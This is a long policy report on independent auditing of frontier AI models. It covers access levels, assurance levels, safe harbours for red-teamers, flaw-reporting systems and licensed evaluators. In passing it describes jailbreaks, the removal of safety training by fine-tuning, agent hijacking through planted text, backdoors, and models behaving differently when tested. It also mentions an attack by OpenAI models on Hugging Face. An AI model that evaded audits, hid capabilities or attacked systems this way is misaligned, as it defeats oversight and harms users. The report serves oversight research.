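The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define independence, set qualifications for assessors or include rules on conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which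 sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the gaps are plain from the accord's text.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have pushed for government guardrails, so supporting voluntary testing doesn't always mean opposing law. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

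The administration and the companies added some dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. So the auditors may start work before the companies have settled the standards for the controls under audit.

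An earlier set of promises suggests that companies don't all act the same way after signing the same commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and eight more followed in September. The commitments included internal and external testing before release, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* later scored the companies on their public conduct. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the scores varied widely. The scores don't count work that companies kept private, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest.

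### Who sets the terms

Critics object that the company under test decides what outsiders examine, how long they have and what they may publish. A company can leave its most worrying system out of the contract, or send the model so late that testers only have time for a quick test, as SecureBio found with GPT-6 Astra. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that critics compare this arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis.

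The developer's control is easiest to document in publication. OpenAI reviews outside reports for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, and a company that can withhold approval over accuracy can delay a finding it disputes. Under one of its contract excerpts, researchers may publish non-commercial work on the public version of a model after launch without approval, and they may freely use most other confidential information after two years. OpenAI's control is therefore tightest before release, when a bad result would matter most.

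The company also controls what its staff may tell evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, have said they believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this.

OpenAI replies that it can share sensitive material only under confidentiality, and that its reviews have not stopped outside work from being published. It points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. In October 2026 it also said that it was finalising contracts to embed outside assessors in the company. Evaluators had already demanded more, including full editorial control, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories.

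The published reports are evidence in OpenAI's favour, and METR confirmed that the review of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report changed none of its conclusions. But a list of approved reports doesn't show the reports OpenAI held back or the tests it never commissioned. OpenAI's answer is weakest on the time allowed for testing, because its published principles for working with assessors cover confidentiality, access and payment but set no minimum number of days for a test.

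## The case for auditors with access to non-public information

A company's shareholders cannot inspect its invoices and bank statements, so an accounting firm does this for them and reports whether the published accounts are accurate. Supporters of frontier AI auditing want a similar arrangement for claims about safety. They accept that a developer knows its own systems best, but argue that if the decisive evidence is inside the company, outsiders need to see it there. Publishing everything would be a poor substitute, since the details of a safeguard can help people who want to break it, and few readers could interpret a training log.

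Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed version of this view in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against the relevant standards. Private firms and non-profits would carry out the audits, while governments would set minimum rules for auditors and penalise negligent ones. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could carry out such audits. Each author need not agree with every claim in the paper.

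Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that launched alongside the paper. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI does not intend to sell audits, but in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage mentions plans for pilots with companies. Its donors include current and former employees of AI developers. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is a specialist insurer that wants auditors to check compliance with standards it is writing. Five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models.

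### Why the audit should cover the whole company

The proposal has eight principles. An audit should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors should assess the company as a whole, state how confident they are in their findings, and have deep enough access to justify that confidence. They should revise their findings as systems change. They should also be independent experts, use rigorous and traceable methods, and report their results clearly.

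The demand to audit whole companies departs furthest from current practice. Brundage repeated it in April on a podcast, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). An auditor can assess the tested model correctly and still misjudge the risks the company poses. The company may be running a riskier model internally, or have built one with fewer safeguards for a particular customer. A model that passed its tests can become more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the harm when software splits the task into many innocent-looking steps. Even if the public product is well protected, a thief may be able to copy the model from a poorly protected training server.

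Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor mistakes a part for the whole. To avoid such errors, they want auditors to examine models, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records, for example, might reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned.

They also compared outside testing as it stood in January 2026 with the system they want, and found a gap on nine dimensions:

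- reporting: system cards often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name
- access: most evaluators saw little more than an ordinary customer does
- rigour: outsiders could put in only a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams
- standardisation: companies negotiated each contract separately and kept the terms confidential
- continuous monitoring: evaluators took one-off snapshots, and nobody knew how long the results stayed valid
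- scope: testers concentrated on what models can do and rarely examined how companies make decisions
- scale: only a few developers took part, and the authors knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release
- independence: evaluators relied on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money
- maturity of the field: probably only a few hundred people worked on this full-time

Some of these judgements rest on the authors' experience, because little about outside tests is public. Several of the problems they describe are mundane. For example, a provider under heavy load may switch to a compressed or weaker version of a model without telling anyone. An evaluator might then report that the model failed a dangerous task when only the weaker version had attempted it. An auditor who could read the server logs would notice the switch. The scope of outside evaluation has widened since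 January, mainly through METR's work on the internal use of AI at four developers.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable verdict even if one auditor took much more on trust than the other. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much the auditor checked directly. They offer their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

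| Level | Time and access | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, its written reasoning, filters on or off, some internal information | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
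| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | The company's own tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full internals of all models, any document or decision, constant monitoring | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
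| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by separate teams | The company kept to the rules even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At AAL-2, most of the evidence comes from the auditor's own checks, including whether the model under audit is the one customers get. AAL-3 would expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the parties have no reason to trust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

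Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has also read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. It could not have judged this by testing through the public interface.

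In January they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. They thought each would require substantial investment. These dates look optimistic. In October 2026, after the White House accord, CNBC still listed how much access outside evaluators would get as an unanswered question.

The comparison with accounting also raises doubts about auditors. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and they designed the upper two levels partly for that reason. But those levels did not exist in January, so the only audits a company could buy were the ones least likely to catch it lying. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent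 AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, instead draws a comparison with the credit rating agencies, which gave their top rating to packages of risky loans before the crash of 2008. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Scholl was criticising a plan for government-licensed evaluators, but the same could happen with any auditor the client can replace.

Auditors also need specific claims to check, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers' claims about their safeguards are often vague. An auditor could check a claim that filters stop 95% of a specified set of attacks, but would struggle to verify that they are "robust". More precise claims would make audits more useful even if access stayed the same.

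### The argument that black-box access is not enough

The case for deeper access is older than AVERI. When *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was written, outside auditors of proprietary models could, as far as the public knew, do little more than send prompts and read the answers. A harmful answer proves that a model can fail, but there are far too many possible prompts for any practical number of harmless answers to prove that it can't. Testers have to guess which prompts matter, and the result depends heavily on those guesses.

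Testers rely less on guesswork when they have access to a model's internals. In attacks on image-recognition systems, a white-box tester can calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would alter the output, and use it to find a failure. Text is harder because a tester can't change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workable approximations. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed through white-box work on open models. This is good evidence for white-box methods, but it also means that outsiders without special access can sometimes get part of the benefit by developing attacks on an open model.

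A model's internals may also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor with black-box access can only compare many conversations, but one with white-box access can train a simple classifier on the model's activations to predict which politics the user mentioned. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

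A further category, outside-the-box access, covers material other than the model itself, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This material can help an auditor decide what to test. If the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, for example, the auditor might first test for prejudices common in that country.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, on the grounds that it lets auditors test the particular system under audit, shows how that system would behave in practice, and carries less risk than deeper access. This holds for ordinary use if customers get the version that was tested and the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since the defence of black-box access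 does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

Since then, some evaluators have been able to see a model's chain of thought or use helpful-only versions. The British and American government institutes have received several versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety classifiers, the filters that screen prompts and answers, along with design details and scores. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. The evidence that white-box access helps evaluators find more problems comes mainly from open models, and it is not yet known whether the gain is as large on closed frontier systems. Stephen Casper co-authored the 2024 paper and both January 2026 papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

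### A taxonomy of access for dangerous-capability tests

A developer may give evaluators a lot of one kind of access and little of another. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They divide the information into four types: training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the company's own tests, and its safeguards. For each type, disclosure can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the company's own tests, minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no assurance that they don't contradict the evaluator's results. Substantial disclosure would add the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure would add the full reports and transcripts.

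They combine these into three Access Levels:

- AL1 gives black-box access, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the chain of thought, with basic information and at least 20 business days.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities of the words in an answer, the responses of the safety filters, and a detailed account of the company's test methods.
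- AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, complete internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 business days.

The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, but describes three standards for meeting its requirements: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. The matching is their own interpretation of the code, and they warn that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance.

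Actual tests have often fallen short even of AL1. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach". They think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably address any that remain.

One kind of access can partly compensate for another. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who tries a thousand times still has more than a one-in-three chance (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37) of never seeing it. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each word could calculate the chance of that answer directly, which saves time. This works best for short answers, since a long set of instructions can be worded in many ways. In other cases there is no substitute. A backdoor, a hidden trigger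 that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find from outside even with complete documentation. Extra documents also do little for a tester who has no time to read them.

Access Levels are easy to confuse with AI Assurance Levels. An Access Level describes what an evaluator received for one test, and an Assurance Level how far a reader can rely on an audit. The boundaries also differ, since Brundage and colleagues include scores for possible next words at their lowest Assurance Level, whereas Charnock and colleagues put them at Access Level 2 (AL2).

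### One claim at four depths of access

Suppose a developer states that its new model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

A tester with only the public interface could report that the model, with its safeguards on, refused or gave useless answers to a set of prompts. That is useful to know because an ordinary customer would get the same results. But the tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, and query limits may leave too few answers for firm statistics. The report would therefore support little more than the claim that the tester did not get serious help. The test also takes place after the model is already on sale.

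Testers can use a helpful-only version of a model to distinguish inability from refusal. If it fails as the standard version did, the model seems to lack the ability, at least with the prompts and tools used. If it succeeds, the developer's claim depends entirely on the safeguards, which the tester should then attack. SecureBio's DNA-screening tests of GPT-5.6 Sol followed this pattern. Seeing the chain of thought would also help.

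Fine-tuning tests for abilities that prompting doesn't bring out. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training. If a model still fails after competent training on relevant biology, the tester can make a much stronger claim about the worst case, such as a thief stealing the model and retraining it. Failure after clumsy training is weak evidence, and success also needs careful interpretation because the tester may have taught the model something new. The result is also less relevant to ordinary customers if the company doesn't let them retrain the model.

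Internal documents let the tester check the claim against what the company knows. Training records might show that the developer tried to remove dangerous biology papers, and how many it missed. Full test reports might reveal that an internal team got a worrying result with a better harness, or that the company published only the scores with safeguards switched on. Deployment records would show whether customers get the same filters as the tester did. If none of these problems turned up, the tester could say that the developer's evidence supports its claim and that nothing in the files contradicts it. But if the company chose the files, the tester is still assuming that it left nothing important out. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the tests and interview the people who ran them.

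Even with all four, "serious help" remains a judgement about what a person could do in a real laboratory, and examining the model's internals is not enough to settle it.

### What deeper access costs

An evaluator with deep access holds information that a competitor or a criminal would want. Charnock and colleagues mention ways to bypass safeguards, weaknesses in the filters, and word probabilities that could reveal parts of the model's design. A malicious evaluator might use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. An honest one who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of this, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their rivals.

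Remote access adds the risk of stolen credentials. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort the threats by how capable an attacker must be and how much malice is involved. At one extreme, someone on the team accidentally makes an access key public, and anyone who finds it can query the model. In the middle, a moderately skilled attacker gets a password by sending an evaluator a convincing email, or an evaluator leaves credentials in an unprotected folder. At the other extreme, a government breaks into the evaluator's systems to steal the model. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show where to put defences but not how often an attack would succeed.

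The demand on staff is less dramatic but more certain. Someone at the developer must set up accounts, prepare documents, answer questions and supervise sensitive work, often in the weeks before a launch, when the same people are busiest. A longer test takes more supervision and may delay the release. The model may also change during the 20 days, in which case the evaluator will have tested a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, which would at least save both sides from negotiating anew each time.

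### Which safeguards are in use

Evaluators already sign non-disclosure agreements and query models over an API, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Developers can offer fine-tuning in the same way, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 in 2023. Casper and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which auditors write their tests on a mock model that they can inspect fully, then submit the tests to run on the real one. They wrote that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was an open research problem.

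Controlled access to confidential information is common in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and companies negotiating a merger let selected people read confidential files in isolated "clean rooms". Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site work for AI, but in 2025 they thought compulsory cross-border inspections were unfeasible without an international authority. Voluntary visits don't need one, and a few evaluators have worked on site at AI developers in 2026. California's governor has asked experts whether the state should require this and set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

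Privacy-preserving technology is further from routine use. The most promising kind is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The developer could put in a model and the evaluator could put in questions, without either seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but as of January 2026 they had tested it only on small systems not in commercial use. Tlaie and Farrell were unsure whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. They considered homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, far from ready for modern language models.

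Vetting is the least developed of the remedies, although it needs no new technology. Charnock and colleagues point to background checks, accounts that expire automatically and rules that limit each person to the files they need, all of which are routine in other industries. Some evaluators, such as METR, have strict rules of their own. Brundage and colleagues want a formal accreditation scheme, with different grades and specialisms, that could withdraw an auditor's status for misconduct. Without a widely accepted scheme, each developer has to judge whether an evaluator will keep information confidential, and a developer that would rather not admit outsiders can always cite security.

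## The case for open outside research with legal protection

Supporters of open research want to rely much more on people who test released models without an invitation. They think a few invited organisations will miss most faults, because a small group can't cover every language, profession and kind of user. In their view, anyone who tests in good faith should be safe from lawsuits and account bans, and should know where to report what they find.

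*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise publicly not to sue outside researchers and not to block their access. Many of the paper's 23 authors test AI systems themselves, so they know the difficulties firsthand and would also benefit from the promises.

### What a wider group can find

Outsiders have found serious faults in models already on sale. They got past safeguards by writing in languages with little training text, and removed them through the developers' own fine-tuning services. The artist Reid Southen, working with Gary Marcus, showed that the image generator Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem", which a team hired to test for biological weapons was unlikely to look for.

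Outsiders can also check the work of invited evaluators, who often publish under a contract and may want another invitation. A researcher with an ordinary account can repeat a published test on the product and, if the result differs, report it without asking permission.

But more researchers would not automatically broaden coverage. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared AI companies' reporting policies with 320 public incidents and several years of academic security papers. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while companies and academics both concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. To close that gap, the field would need people such as teachers, nurses and speakers of neglected languages, as well as more security specialists.

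### What deters researchers

Developers' terms of service usually forbid users to elicit harmful content, so someone who checks whether a model will write hate speech breaks the same rule as someone who wants the hate speech. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Such bans can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions and interrupt other work that depends on the account.

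Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses technical protections on copyrighted works. The law is unsettled on whether a cleverly worded prompt counts as either. OpenAI came close to arguing that one can when, in defending itself against the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

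Both laws can also lead to criminal charges. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. But *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that HackerOne's Ilona Cohen thinks the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the campaign group Disclose.io, found that none of the ten state bills it reviewed has a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI.

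It is hard to tell how much research these risks prevent. The 2024 paper relies on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out people the risks had already deterred. Some of those they spoke to chose milder subjects or shared results only with friends. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and all the discoveries they list were made without the protection they propose. These discoveries are good evidence that outsiders find important faults, but weaker evidence that a safe harbour would lead them to find many more.

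### The two safe harbours

Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who follows its published research rules. It treats their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, gives up any claim against them for bypassing protections, and waives the parts of its terms that forbid the tests. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was done in good faith.

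In return, the researcher must test only the systems the company has listed, avoid harming users, and report faults promptly. She must keep the details of those faults confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she comes across private data, she must stop, report it, and delete her copies.

The promise gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides what good faith means, since it could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues therefore regard independent judgement of good faith as the most important condition. Even then, a company can waive only its own claims and cannot bind prosecutors, so the government would have to protect researchers who test whether an image model will produce illegal pictures. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) observe in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encourages companies to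 protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research.

The technical safe harbour deals with account bans. It is harder to provide, because a company has to react to a suspicious prompt before it knows who wrote it or why. One solution is for a university or public body to approve researchers in advance, issue their access keys and answer for any misuse. Meta has tried something similar with its social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The other is an independent appeal after a suspension, with a duty to restore accounts closed by mistake.

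Developers already run access programmes, some with free credits, but they choose who gets in. OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to commission, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year, as Johnson reports. Companies may never tell applicants that they have been rejected. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants. Letting universities choose the researchers would reduce that favouritism, although universities can have favourites too.

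### Getting a report to everyone affected

A researcher who has found a flaw still has to tell the right people. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed standard flaw reports and coordinated disclosure, in which everyone who can fix a flaw hears about it before the public does, and they agree on when to publish. The FLARE-AI reporting form, now a working demonstration, grew out of that proposal.

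For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues surveyed existing reporting systems and found that many researchers did not know where to report faults, even to OpenAI or Anthropic. Most forms asked only for the model's name, but developers also needed to know the version and whether the researcher had used a website, an API or another company's product. The survey found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same fault.

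People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first say whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even holding evidence of such material can be a crime, so the system directs people reporting it to the proper authorities instead of accepting a submission. Everyone else fills in at least six fields and can choose recipients from a list. The report is machine-readable, so software can match it to the companies concerned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar system of subscriptions, in which Meta might receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3" and a government agency every report about cybersecurity.

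A shared channel that stored reports of unfixed faults would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not keep the reports by default. Companies may also worry that working together on a fix could violate competition law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed US bill meant to remove that worry for legitimate work on AI security.

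### What developers offered in 2026

OpenAI's legal protection is the broadest of those described here. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. As of November 2025, its bug bounty rules protected research on "model issues" that followed its policy, and OpenAI aimed to authorise publication of a vulnerability within 90 days. The bug bounty did not pay for jailbreaks, because OpenAI considered them problems for longer research rather than separate, fixable bugs.

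Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email but offers less legal certainty. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* leaves out red-teaming and adversarial testing of the company's models, so the policy's safe harbour doesn't clearly apply to that work. Anthropic also reserves the "sole determination" of whether a researcher acted in good faith, a condition criticised in the 2024 proposal. Researchers must wait for written notice before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for giving that notice. The company's bug bounty rules of May 2026 keep the same wording on good faith, and its HackerOne entry at that time did not list the platform's AI safe harbour as adopted.

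The voluntary safe harbour of January 2026, HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, is wider than most companies' own terms. It covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which would include bias. A company that adopts it waives conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. Researchers may fall outside the protection if they withhold findings until someone pays or copy the system to build a rival product. The statement contains no promise to restore a suspended account, so it provides the legal protections proposed in 2024 but not all of the technical ones.

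Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues examined, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

Companies accept reports about more kinds of faults than they pay for. Eleven policies in that survey mentioned jailbreaks, but only three treated them as eligible. In October 2025, Google launched an AI reward programme that pays up to $20,000 for attacks such as those that change a victim's account. The programme excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems, which Google asks users to report through the product itself, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

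OpenAI (2026) went somewhat further in March with a public bounty for safety problems. It covers attacks in which text planted by an outsider takes control of a user's AI agent, for example to steal the user's data. SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $7,500. The public bounty still excludes general jailbreaks, but a separate private programme pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biological safeguards. Under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in July, this larger reward is open only to applicants whom the company selects and who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

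### One leak, from discovery to publication

Suppose a doctoral student finds that a prompt full of repeated words makes a chatbot print strangers' names and phone numbers from its training data. She has to run the prompt several times to confirm the result, but the company's monitoring system flags this as an attack and closes the account she needs for her thesis. She then gets similar leaks from two other companies' models, and running the prompt has now violated all three companies' terms of service.

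The first company's security form excludes reports about model output. The second company has only a feedback button, and she can't find any address for the third. She sends what she can. The first company eventually adds a filter without telling anyone else, and the second never replies. A pharmacy that built its help desk on the third model doesn't know anything is wrong. Publishing now would show attackers how to get people's phone numbers from two unfixed models. Her supervisor suggests another topic, but if she stays silent, the next person to discover the prompt may sell it.

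Under the proposed arrangements, all three companies have published their rules in advance. The researcher runs only as many tests as the rules allow, stops when she has enough evidence, and deletes the personal data she obtained. One company suspends her account anyway, but restores it after an appeal. She fills in a single report giving the prompt, the model versions, how she reached each model and how often it leaked personal data, with the names blacked out. The system sends the report to the three developers and to a coordinator, who warns the pharmacy.

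The coordinator proposes publication in 90 days. Two companies fix the fault, and the student checks that the prompt no longer works. The third asks for and gets another two weeks. The student then publishes the method and the leak rates. If anyone could download one of the models, its developer could not fix the copies already in use, so she might leave out the exact prompt.

A student who found such a leak in 2026 would have got only some of this help. OpenAI's safe harbour should have covered her tests, but Anthropic's might not have. Anthropic would also have asked her to send a separate report to every other company affected. Google pays for attacks that leak sensitive information without a user's approval, but she might have had to argue that this covers strangers' information leaked from the training data. FLARE-AI would have let her write one report and download it to send to each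 company.

### Misuse, weak reports and unreleased models

Critics worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on a later review of what a person did, not on what they called themselves. Someone who extracted a recipe for a nerve agent and reported nothing would not be protected. This reply is convincing for the legal safe harbour but less so for the technical one, because a later investigation can't undo the release of dangerous information. Advance approval seems justified for the most dangerous subjects, even though it gives up some of the openness that supporters want.

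Large numbers of worthless reports are already a practical problem. According to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), the project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, announced that it would close its bug bounty because of the volume of poor AI-written submissions, some of which described functions that did not exist. HackerOne now issues a final warning for a first offence of this kind, a year's suspension for a second and a permanent ban for a third. pwnkit makes an AI tool for finding security flaws, so it has an interest in how platforms treat such reports.

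Developers can ask for better evidence. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports written by AI. OpenAI accepts an agent hijacking only if it succeeds at least half the time. But strict thresholds also exclude real faults. An attack that works one time in ten would fail OpenAI's test, yet it could still harm many people if a criminal tried it on thousands. Easier reporting could also make the flood of reports worse, since a form that reaches a dozen companies at once would send bad reports to all of them. Longpre and colleagues have tried FLARE-AI with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it speeds up the handling of reports.

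Open research covers only models that companies have released. A safe harbour protects people who test the public product, but it doesn't give them a helpful-only version, training records or a view of what the company's own agents do internally. Longpre and colleagues limited their proposal to released systems and considered testing before release necessary too. Outsiders will therefore find some dangers only after customers have encountered them, and they won't be able to test a company's most capable model if the company keeps it for internal use.

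## The case for licensed evaluators and tests required by law

Auditors can examine a developer's internal models only with the developer's permission. Supporters of legal requirements argue that voluntary testing is not oversight, because the company can stop it when the results become inconvenient. They want a public authority to decide who may evaluate AI systems and when a company must accept an evaluation.

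At present, the company sets the terms of an evaluation whether or not it pays the evaluator, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026). Even an investigation of an incident can depend on the company responsible. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

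### How an independent verification organisation would work

Most American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe in detail how this could work. One of their examples is an AI tutor for schools that a software company built on another developer's frontier model.

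Lawmakers first decide which uses of AI need an outside check. They might consider how severe and reversible the harm could be, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether an existing regulator can already assess the system. A company might use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and only the screening may need a check by an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO should not decide which uses need checking, because it could impose its own view of which risks matter.

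A separate body designates the organisations that may evaluate models. It need not be part of the government; ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, is a non-profit. Such a body could already check an applicant's expertise, quality controls and conflicts of interest, and it would approve each applicant only for particular kinds of work. An organisation approved to evaluate AI classroom tutors could not test a model's hacking skills without separate approval.

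A standards body sets some of the criteria, which are minimum requirements for any evaluation, such as acceptable methods and the treatment of uncertainty. Before testing the tutor, the IVO writes a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence it needs from the company. If the company objects to a request for information, it proposes an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. Kalkar and colleagues borrow part of this procedure from the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms can propose other data when researchers ask for access.

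The IVO must also draw an evaluation boundary, which defines what its finding applies to. For the tutor, the boundary would include the version of the underlying model, the software around it, the pupils' ages, and what teachers can see and overrule. The IVO would also list anything it left out. A favourable finding on maths lessons for fourteen-year-olds would not apply to a counselling service for the same pupils, or to the model developer's other products.

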